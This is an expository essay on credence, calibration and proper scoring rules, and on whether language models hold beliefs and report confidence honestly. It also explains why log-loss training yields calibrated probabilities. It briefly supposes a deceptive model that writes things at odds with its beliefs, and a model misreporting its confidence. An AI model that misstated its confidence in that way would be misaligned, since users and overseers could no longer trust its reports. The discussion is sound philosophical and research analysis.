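- (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 if A is true
- (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.52 if A is false

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 in both cases, so the agent could have been closer to the truth without learning anything about A.

A square can represent the two credences, with the credence in A along the bottom and the credence in not-A up the side. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off that line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both corners. Any point off the line can be moved closer to both corners in this way, but a point on the line can't be moved closer to one corner without moving it farther from the other. Joyce proves that incoherent credences can always be improved in this way, for any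 number of claims and any measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions.

Critics can object to the choice of measure. If inaccuracy is plain distance rather than squared distance, both pairs score 1.00 whichever way A turns out, so the argument fails. One of Joyce's conditions excludes plain distance by requiring that, if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. He argues that without this condition, someone could raise their confidence and become less accurate, then raise it again by the same amount and return to their original accuracy. Plain distance never has this result, so his example doesn't rule it out.

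A better reply is that plain distance is not a proper score. It rewards exaggeration even without new evidence, so it is a poor guide to what a careful believer should aim for.

Another objection is that accuracy isn't all that matters. If the agent has good evidence that supports 0.6 for A, the sensible correction is to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A. But that pair has a squared error of 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if A is false, so it isn't certain to improve on the original 0.52. Only pairs very close to 0.5 and 0.5 are certain to improve on it, and the evidence doesn't support those. *Accuracy and Evidence* (Pettigrew, 2013) considers whether matching the evidence is a separate goal.

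The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* offers a tentative reply. Philosophers have also derived rules about evidence from the pursuit of accuracy, including the standard rule for revising credences when new evidence arrives. If enough of these derivations succeed, evidence may matter because it helps people be accurate. Even so, the case of 0.6 and 0.6 shows only that the agent has gone wrong somewhere, not which credence to change.

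### What ties a credence to the world

Coherence is a weak requirement, which the forecaster who gives rain in the Sahara 0.99 every day can meet. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, adds a link to the world. Unlike de Finetti, he thinks that subjectivists should believe in objective chances, such as the chance that a tritium atom will decay within a year. His Principal Principle is that a reasonable person matches credence to known chance:

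C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

Here C is a reasonable initial set of credences, and E is any other admissible evidence, which for Lewis means roughly evidence that bears on A only through A's chance.

Suppose you are certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon. If you learn that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses and remain certain about the chance, your credence in heads should stay at 0.5. After noon, a fairly reliable witness reports that the noon toss landed heads. This evidence is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome, and your credence should now be close to 1.

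The principle also covers uncertainty about the chance itself. Lewis imagines someone with a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35%, and 0.51 that it is 80%. That person's credence in heads should be the weighted average:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

*The Principal Principle and Subjective Bayesianism* (Wallmann and Williamson, 2019) argues that the principle is in tension with another part of subjectivism, the treatment of conditional degrees of belief as conditional probabilities.

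Lewis's principle is little help with a claim about who the third president was, because the chance that the claim is true is either 0 or 1, and anyone who knew which would already know the answer. In such cases, the evidence should guide credence. Lennertz uses "evidential probability" for the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, and he defends the view that every credence is a thought about this quantity.

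A variant of Amy's case is a problem for that view. A mathematician tells her that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Her evidence now settles the question, so the evidential probability is 0 or 1. But she can't do the mathematics, and a credence of 0.5 still seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a probability of 0.5 as a guide to action without believing that it is the true one. Language models often face the same kind of question. A model asked whether a very large number is prime has all the information it needs to answer, but without a long calculation, a probability between 0 and 1 may be the best it can give.

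### Ten claims at 0.9

Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of ten claims is false but has no idea which, and gives each claim a credence of 0.9. These credences are coherent and fit the evidence. They are also perfectly calibrated, because nine of the ten claims are true. But because they are all the same, they don't help anyone identify the false claim.

The ten figures also do not determine how likely it is that all ten claims are true. This agent should give that a credence of 0, since it knows that one is false. An agent with the same ten credences that regarded the claims as independent should give it 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A reader given an answer with ten claims, each marked 0.9, therefore needs to know how the possible errors are related before relying on the whole answer.

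Joyce uses a similar case against van Fraassen, who had made calibration the test of whether an opinion turns out well. Suppose someone has credences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in four claims, with strong evidence for the first two, and then learns that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to stay confident in the first two and lower the others almost to zero. But the way to guarantee perfect calibration is to ignore the evidence and lower the first two to 0.5, because all four credences are then 0.5 and half the claims are true.

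Joyce concludes that calibration is not a reasonable measure of accuracy. People who judge forecasts by their record can accept this, since they already want forecasts to be informative as well as calibrated. Both sides can use the Brier score, but they disagree about whether it measures only how useful a series of figures has been or also how close a person's beliefs were to the truth.

### When the requirements apply to a language model

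This view assumes an agent with beliefs, and some people doubt that a language model is one. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that some models may have beliefs and others don't. They reject a quick argument that models know the capital of France and must therefore have beliefs about it. People can learn from something that has no knowledge itself, as when they learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow.

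They think a belief is special because it is defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. They grant for the sake of argument that models represent the world, and ask whether any of those representations is also defective if it is false.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that none of a base model's internal states are beliefs. Training adjusts such a model to predict text, so its internal states work properly if they help with prediction. If people often repeat a misconception in writing, a state that leads the model to repeat it is working properly. Post-training can change this standard. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for truthfulness, and those states can become beliefs. They admit that this step needs more work, because raters reward what they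 believe to be true.

They draw the same distinction for coherence. Internet text contradicts itself, so a base model that has learned it well might give more than 0.5 to both a claim and its negation without being at fault. On this account, doing so would be a failing in a model trained for truthfulness, because the world contains no contradictions and Joyce's accuracy argument applies to such a model.

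A model's credences also need a definition, because the network assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways to say yes and all the ways to say no:

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This is almost the same calculation as P(True), and the division leaves out evasive replies. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so researchers can test whether they do. A phrase like "I am quite certain" is a comment on the credence and doesn't count toward it. The phrase is appropriate only if the credence is high. The same should hold for a written "0.95", which could therefore misreport the credence.

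Joyce's point about thermometers applies here too. Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can greatly change its token probability, so differently worded questions may well yield different "credences" in the same claim. Hofweber and colleagues also limit their definition to models that don't lie. They say any incoherence it reveals is hard to judge, since a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness may be incoherent either because it reasons badly or because it learned that text well.

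### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to arguments that infer from a model's training goal that it has no beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so was useful. A model could likewise track the truth as a means of predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, but say that prediction would still be the standard for the model's internal states. The disagreement is over whether a state counts as a belief because of its purpose or because of what it does. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answers, what the state does seems more important.

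Economists can find out a person's credences by offering bets or by paying according to the Brier score. A model can't receive the payment, and it isn't clear that it would care about it. But researchers can inspect everything the network computes, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a pattern in the network's activity that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree. To find one, researchers train a probe, a small separate program meant to read the pattern from that activity. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a pattern belief-like, each of which a model can meet more or less fully.

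Their first condition is accuracy: the pattern should mostly be right on questions the model ought to know the answer to, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy on a test set isn't enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

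Coherence, the second condition, requires a model's probabilities to follow the laws of probability and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. The model should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities for the two should add up to 1. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass the test.

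Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the pattern work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Otherwise researchers could not use it where they don't already know the answers, which is where they most need it. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found cases where the pattern differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Better methods might still find a more complicated pattern that works for both.

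The last condition, use, requires the model to draw on the pattern when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the pattern and watching the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. General tests are harder to design because nobody fully understands how a model decides what to write. For example, a deceptive model would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one but would write very different things.

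Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets the four conditions. If none does, they think talk of models' beliefs would probably not be very useful. The condition of use also means that a good forecast is not necessarily a credence. For example, a program that displays 0.62 whenever a model rates its answer 7 out of 10 may be perfectly calibrated, but 0.62 is not the model's credence because the model never uses it to decide what to write.

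## The view that a model's figure expresses no belief

A displayed probability such as 0.62 can be useful even if nobody holds a belief of that strength. The same may be true of the figures that a language model produces unaided, such as a written "95%". In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who call a model 75% confident mean it literally. They consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences, or degrees of belief, and argue that even if models do have them, the usual measurements may not track them.

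Keeling and Street's point about meaning rules out two other readings of a model's "confidence". The word isn't just shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers also attribute confidence in claims such as "Fincher directed Fight Club", which aren't about tokens. Keeling and Street also deny that it refers to any useful number one can extract from a model, because many of these researchers say they want honest models, which report their own internal state accurately. Someone who only wanted a useful number wouldn't care whether it matched anything inside the model. This is good evidence that the researchers are looking for an internal state that the number reports, but not that they have found one.

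### Evidence that models have credences

A model's own reports are weak evidence of whether it has degrees of confidence. It learned to write from people who do, so it might write "I'm fairly sure" either way.

A better argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, starts from what models can do. A model can move through a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout would explain this ability. But Keeling and Street think that statistical patterns in language might explain it too, and that nobody has shown credences to be the better explanation.

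They are also cautious about probes. A network's activity evidently carries information about truth, but that information need not be a belief. If a model had desires that were stronger for true claims, a probe could detect those desires instead of beliefs. A pattern that separates true sentences from false ones also need not come in degrees the way a credence does.

### From the probability of "Yes" to a credence

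Even if models have credences, reading one from token probabilities requires a rule that connects the probability of a word with confidence in a claim. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and test three on the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

Imagine that the network gives these probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" together | 0.14 |
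| "No" and its equivalents | 0.16 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| "triangle" and other irrelevant words | 0.08 |

The simple bridge principle takes the probability of "Yes", 0.50, as the model's credence in the claim. But "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, and there is no reason to ignore their probabilities.

The additive principle adds the probabilities of all the affirmative words, which gives a credence of 0.64 that Fincher directed the film. The same method gives a credence of 0.16 that he did not. These add up to only 0.80 because the rest of the probability went to words that neither affirm nor deny the claim, including unrelated words like "triangle".

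The normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the total for all affirmative and negative words:

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in this way. Keeling and Street object that this definition discards "probably" along with "triangle", even though "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim. If "Yes" counts because of its meaning, "probably" should count too. But there is no obvious way to include it. The 0.12 that the network assigns to "probably" measures how likely the word is, while the word itself expresses a degree of confidence in the claim, and nobody has a rule for combining the two.

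Even a rule that did so could give a different result if the question were worded "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street think it would be arbitrary to prefer one wording over the other.

These objections show that no simple formula gives a model's exact credence, but not that the formulas are poor estimates. If "probably" had a probability of 0.01, how we counted it would hardly matter, and a prompt that offers only "True" and "False" can often make its probability that low. The more serious problem is that someone who is 80% sure that Fincher directed the film will answer "yes" every time, not 80 times out of 100. If a model behaved like that person, its probability of "Yes" would be close to 1, and we couldn't infer its credence from that number.

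### Temperature and sampling

The program picks the digits of a stated confidence at random, so a model might write 95% in one reply and 70% in the next. A single reply therefore can't reveal the model's credence directly. Keeling and Street suggest asking many times. If nearly all of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% is a plausible guess. They think human reports work similarly, since a person with a given credence tends to report something near it.

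Researchers can also count how often the network gives each answer, but the counts depend on settings the user chooses. Suppose the network gives the directors Fincher, Coppola and Tarantino probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each name is one token. At a temperature of 1, about 40% of the sampled answers will be Fincher. At 0.5 the share rises to 46%, and at 0.1 to 79%, though the network and the question are the same.

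The sampling method also matters. In top-p sampling, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to exceed a threshold p. With p at 0.5, it drops Tarantino, and Fincher's share becomes 53%. With p at 0.3, only Fincher is left, so the samples agree perfectly. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, has a similar effect. A credence should belong to the model, so it can't depend on the settings a user picks.

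Keeling and Street accept that one combination of temperature and p, with both set to 1, isn't arbitrary. Training typically uses a temperature of 1, so it adjusts the probabilities at that setting to fit the text. Setting p to 1 keeps every token in the draw and so preserves those probabilities. Temperature is therefore a reason to distrust carelessly collected figures, but researchers can avoid the problem by using these settings.

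The remaining problem is that Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make the share of "Fincher" answers match the model's confidence in Fincher, even at the right settings. A theory of why how often an answer is sampled matches how often it is correct would help, but it would establish calibration rather than belief.

### Copying a calibrated person

Keeling and Street quote a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual". Suppose that film critics who write "I'm 90% sure" are right 90% of the time. A model trained on their reviews could learn which kinds of claims they mark "90%" and give similar claims the same figure, without having any confidence of its own.

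This explanation works only if the model is right about as often as the critics. If it gets 60 of those 100 questions right but writes "90%", it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. So simple copying can't explain why a model's figures match its own record on questions where it knows much less than the people it learned from.

A more sophisticated mimic could write what a calibrated person with the model's knowledge would write, but only if something in the network tracked what the model knows, which is much of what the sceptic doubted. Post-training might also produce calibration more simply, by teaching a model to write low figures for questions about obscure films and high ones for questions about famous films. Those figures would depend only on the kind of question, so they would be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones of the same kind. Researchers can test for this by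 checking whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones among equally difficult questions.

### Confidence as more text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that when a model is asked how confident it is, "the answer is more text". In their view, the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often people who express it are right, so its confidence has to be calibrated from outside, for example by adjusting the temperature on questions with known answers. All three are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company with a stake in the alternative they recommend, a model trained directly on numerical records.

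A model's stated confidence is text, but a doctor's "90%" is also words, and whether either expresses a belief depends on what produced it. The claim that models learn by predicting tokens fits a base model better than a model whose post-training rewarded accurate figures. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because models learn by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all they do. The inference ignores post-training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Rejecting it doesn't establish that a model has beliefs, which would require evidence about the trained model.

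Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have the right ones. If so, a model's "95%" isn't even a claim about probability. A user could still treat the figure as evidence, as one treats a tree's rings as evidence of its age, but would need a record of past figures and outcomes to know what it indicates.

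### Goldstein's argument from incoherence

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, tries to show that something about next-word prediction itself keeps a model's answers from fitting together. His argument rests on these premises:

- The network gives each possible next word a probability, and the program either takes the likeliest word or draws one at random.
- In an ideally rational model, token probabilities respect meaning. For example, "yes" after "Is A true?" is as probable as "no" after "Is A not true?"
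- The model spreads its probability over several answers when someone asks how likely an event is or which option it prefers.
- Each question comes in a fresh conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

Take two events, A and B, that can't both happen. In Goldstein's example, the model divides its token probability among three views of how likely they are:

| Token probability of the view | A | B | A or B |
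|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. If the program always takes the likeliest answer, the model will write 30% for A and 40% for B. But two views give 30% for "A or B", so that answer has a token probability of 0.6. The model therefore writes 30%, although its first two answers require 70%. A person unsure which of these views is right would average them and report 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", where the first two figures add up to the third.

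Suppose a model uses its answers as prices for tickets that pay $100, and A and B can't both happen. If it buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30, it loses $40 whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. Random sampling adds further inconsistency, because the model may give different answers to the same question.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 to each of the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it had paid to get back the option it started with.

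Goldstein doesn't think incoherence always rules out belief, since people's preferences may also be circular. But he thinks people can be described as roughly pursuing what they value, with some noise and a few known biases. He attributes a model's failures to its following its token probabilities, whatever answers they produce. He thinks even a coherent representation inside the network would not be a belief, because it doesn't combine with desires to produce coherent actions. He leaves open how much coherence belief requires, and suggests that being coherent as often as people are might be enough.

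The weak premise is that the model spreads its probability over different figures. If the network calculated the average before writing anything, it could give almost all its probability to "21%" for A, "25%" for B and "46%" for "A or B". Those answers would be coherent and respect meaning. Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme predictions, and that text about likelihoods is as varied as text about anything else. But he grants that a powerful model that has already written 30% for A and 40% for B in one conversation could put all its probability on 70% coming next. So the architecture allows near-certainty about a figure. Post-training could also encourage it. If the weights on the three views are right, a model rewarded by the Brier score would do better by always writing "21%" than by writing any of the three original figures.

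His argument therefore describes a way models can fail but doesn't prove that they must. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that models accept sets of bets and trades that are certain to lose money, as he would expect. It also describes such violations as "amenable to intervention", which is harder to reconcile with a permanent limit.

### What people's beliefs are like

Sceptics may be asking more of models than of people. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) imagines an audience that objects to every word a speaker uses for a model's beliefs. The speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how researchers ask for them, and that people's probabilities often break the laws of probability. Philosophers also disagree about whether human credences are mental states. Lennertz mentions the alternative view that they are theoretical posits that help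 explain behaviour.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a model's figure merely because it varies, but a weaker one to Keeling and Street, who already allow for noisy reports. They ask what connects the reports to a credence at all. For people, part of the connection is that stated confidence correlates with actions such as carrying an umbrella or refusing a bet.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a connection of this kind. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked for a numerical probability, two ratings on a five-step scale and 13 yes-or-no decisions, all in separate prompts. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the replies and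 used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder also posed the same choice in three equivalent forms. A model could be told to act when the probability is above one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher inferred probability to act when the choice was a bet, while the strongest models mostly treated the three forms alike. This counts against the view that a stated figure is mere text, at least for capable models making decisions of this type.

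Whether the inferred number is a belief depends on what one thinks belief is. A risk calculator attached to a few decision rules would also pass this test. Those who say that a system has beliefs whenever attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough can accept that result. Keeling and Street, however, understand credences as internal states that cause behaviour, and the test doesn't examine the network's internal states. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything.

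If a model's figure does express a belief, it is also unclear whose belief it is. When two of the models wrote out several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. This partly supports Goldstein's suggestion that any beliefs may belong to a single conversation rather than to the underlying model.

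### Evidence that would move a sceptic

If stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers and token probability all roughly measured one credence, they should move closer together once researchers fix the prompt, temperature and sampling method. Researchers have found wide gaps between stated confidence and token probability, which supports the sceptic, at least about measurement. A large gap means that at least one of the two is a poor measure of any credence the model has, though it could still rank answers well.

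A credence should also respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were confident and accurate when given relevant evidence, and had low confidence when given irrelevant material. It treats some of its results as departures from the standard rules for revising beliefs. An ideal believer would ignore irrelevant material, so a model whose confidence drops because of it is reacting to something other than evidence.

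A model can behave consistently but describe its own behaviour badly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model of each language model's past choices predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute it estimated to be decisive matched the named one only 61% of the time. When the two differed, removing the estimated attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named one. Some disagreements were close calls between attributes, but a sceptic would still expect a model's stated confidence to misdescribe its tendencies in the same way until someone shows otherwise.

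The most direct evidence would come from applying Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use to confidence. Researchers could alter a model's representation of how likely a claim is, then check whether the stated figure and related decisions change to match. If both did, this would supply the causal link that Keeling and Street find missing. If only the figure changed, it would look like text that the model produces separately from its decisions.

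A hospital that accepts a model's answers when the reported probability is above 0.99 doesn't need to settle whether that figure expresses a belief, if it has a good record of the model's accuracy on similar questions. Keeling and Street agree that a calibrated signal is enough for that purpose, whether or not it reflects a credence. A developer who wants to know whether a model is lying about its confidence does need to settle the question, because a model can misreport a credence only if it has one.

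## Why training on text produces calibrated probabilities

The probabilities of base models often match how often their answers are right, even though developers train these models only to predict text and nothing in that training directly rewards them for separating what they know from what they don't. Keeling and Street knew of no mechanism that would make the share of "Fincher" answers match a model's confidence in Fincher. Researchers have since worked out much of a mechanism that would make such a share match the model's accuracy. That mechanism begins with the score used in training.

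### What log loss rewards

During training, a program measures the network's error on each token with the log loss, also called cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that really came next in the text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when that probability was 0.9, 0.69 when it was 0.5, and 4.61 when it was 0.01. The program then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

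Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so it is strictly proper. If a passage continues in a certain way 60% of the time, the network's average loss is lowest when it gives that continuation a probability of 0.6. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) note in *Know When You're Wrong* that the average log loss equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. A perfect predictor of text would therefore match those frequencies exactly. But real models are far from perfect predictors, so this can't fully explain why their probabilities are calibrated.

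A better argument looks at what an imperfect model could easily fix. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, imagine a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss, counting only whether the answer is right, is

0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696

If the model gave 0.6 wherever it now gives 0.7, the loss would fall to

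0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673

To make this change, the model only has to lower its probability by the same amount every time. It doesn't need to learn anything about the individual questions, including which ones it gets wrong. Long training to reduce the loss should already have made such a simple improvement.

### When the argument works

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that for any strictly proper score, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for relabelling its probabilities would lower its expected loss. The rule may use only the probability, not the question. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which the amount that gradual relabelling could reduce the expected loss sets both an upper and a lower limit on the calibration error.

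Minimising a proper score does not always produce calibrated probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, a simple statistical method that converts a measurement into a probability using an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are of one type, with measurements spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are of a second type, with measurements spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two types are equally common, so the correct probability is 0.5 throughout that range. The fitted curve rises across the range, so its probabilities are too low near −1 and too high near 1. Flattening the curve there would reduce the loss, but logistic regression cannot produce a curve that is flat only in the middle.

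A deep network can compute such a correction with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained deep networks to be calibrated. They present this as a heuristic. Their theorem assumes that training has made all the easy improvements, but doesn't prove it.

One can also test a finished model for calibration error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a test that leaves the model fixed and fits corrections that use only its predicted probabilities. If a correction reduces the loss on fresh text, the calibration error is at least as large as that reduction. A small reduction doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because a more flexible correction might have reduced the loss further.

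### Early evidence from multiple-choice tests

The first good evidence came from lettered multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Across many tasks, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters were close to how often those letters were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model was also well calibrated when it judged whether a proposed answer was true or false, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1.

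The result depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even when given 20 solved examples.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams that researchers still reproduce. They cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. GPT-4's points lay close to the diagonal before post-training and much further from it afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) still starts from this pattern, in which post-training damages good calibration.

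### From tokens to meanings

Log loss trains token probabilities directly, so calibration on lettered options is not very surprising. Calibration on free-form answers is harder to explain, because training never checks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Calibration on tokens also guarantees little about facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. They are naturally calibrated on tokens but write mostly gibberish. Small errors can also matter more in longer text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) cites a theorem that, in the worst case, a low log loss gives little control over what a model writes at length.

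Nakkiran and colleagues ask whether base models are calibrated on the meanings of their answers. They sample replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and group those with the same meaning. They take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the replies as the model's confidence.

Their Theorem 7 extends the earlier equivalence to this setting. A model is perfectly calibrated on meanings if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind lowers its log loss on whole answers. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording in the largest group by a factor that depends only on that group's share, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For instance, a factor of 0.643 turns a share of 0.7 into 0.6. The theorem holds for any rule that sorts replies into groups, even if the groups have nothing to do with meaning.

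A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to make this adjustment without seeing the finished answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, and half of the model's replies begin with "Astana" and half with "It's". (The figures are invented.) The replies that begin with "It's" go on to name Astana 40% of the time and Almaty, the former capital, 60% of the time. Astana's total share is

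0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

To reduce this to 0.6 by the rule above, the network must lower the probability of starting with "Astana" from 0.50 to 0.43 and raise that of "It's" from 0.50 to 0.57. If the reply starts with "It's", the network must also lower the probability of "Astana" from 0.40 to 0.30. The size of the first change depends on Astana's share of all replies and on its share of the replies that begin with "It's". The network therefore needs information about its likely answer before it writes the first word.

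Nakkiran and colleagues connect this requirement to calibration in three steps, with different degrees of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If the network can predict the shares of its own answers, it can easily learn the adjustment | Partly proved: a small circuit can compute the adjustment from those shares, but nobody has proved that training would find it |
| If an adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining leaves nothing to gain from it | An assumption, supported by a proof of a weaker claim about choosing the best network from a family of slightly larger ones |
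| If no such adjustment would lower the loss, the model is calibrated on meanings | Proved, in both directions |

The network has to be able to predict that it will output "Astana" 70% of the time. This is a fact about the model, not about Kazakhstan, so the network doesn't have to identify the right answer. If the theory is correct, researchers can therefore predict whether a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions without having the answers to any of them.

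The theory covers only the confidence in the most common answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers together would involve far too many adjustments for a network to learn.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions were school word problems (GSM8K), mathematics problems mostly at competition level (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by string matching or, where that failed, with another language model.

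The theory predicts calibration in base models that answer without reasoning first. Nearly all such models tested were well calibrated on all four sets, including those with under a billion parameters. Full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as short ones, although a sentence can express the same answer in many ways.

Nakkiran and colleagues treat calibration on several sets of questions at once as a case of multicalibration. Their argument applies if the network can also identify which set a question belongs to, which is easy when the sets are trivia and arithmetic.

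The theory does not predict calibration in models whose later training rewards something other than predicting text. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. A comparison within one Mistral family suggests that the training objective matters more than whether a model is post-trained. A version trained further on sample replies, still with log loss, was better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between replies.

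### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

Base models that reasoned step by step were instead underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 lines of reasoning reach the right number, while the other 20 make different mistakes and reach different wrong numbers. The most common answer has a share of 0.6, which is taken as the model's confidence. If most problems turn out like this, the most common answer is right almost every time, so 0.6 is much too low.

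The same base models were calibrated on these kinds of problem when they had to answer at once, so mathematics wasn't the cause of the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of predicting the answer before reasoning. When a model answers at once, it can predict roughly how often it will give each number and adjust its probabilities at the first token. It usually can't make that adjustment when it reasons, because it can't tell where its reasoning will end. Reasoning adds computation that the network could not do in a single step, which makes it helpful but also makes its result hard to predict.

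A reply picked at random from the 50 still has a 0.6 probability of being correct. That figure is too low only for the answer that wins the vote. It also doesn't measure how well the confidence that reasoning models state in words matches their accuracy. That match depends on the models' later training.

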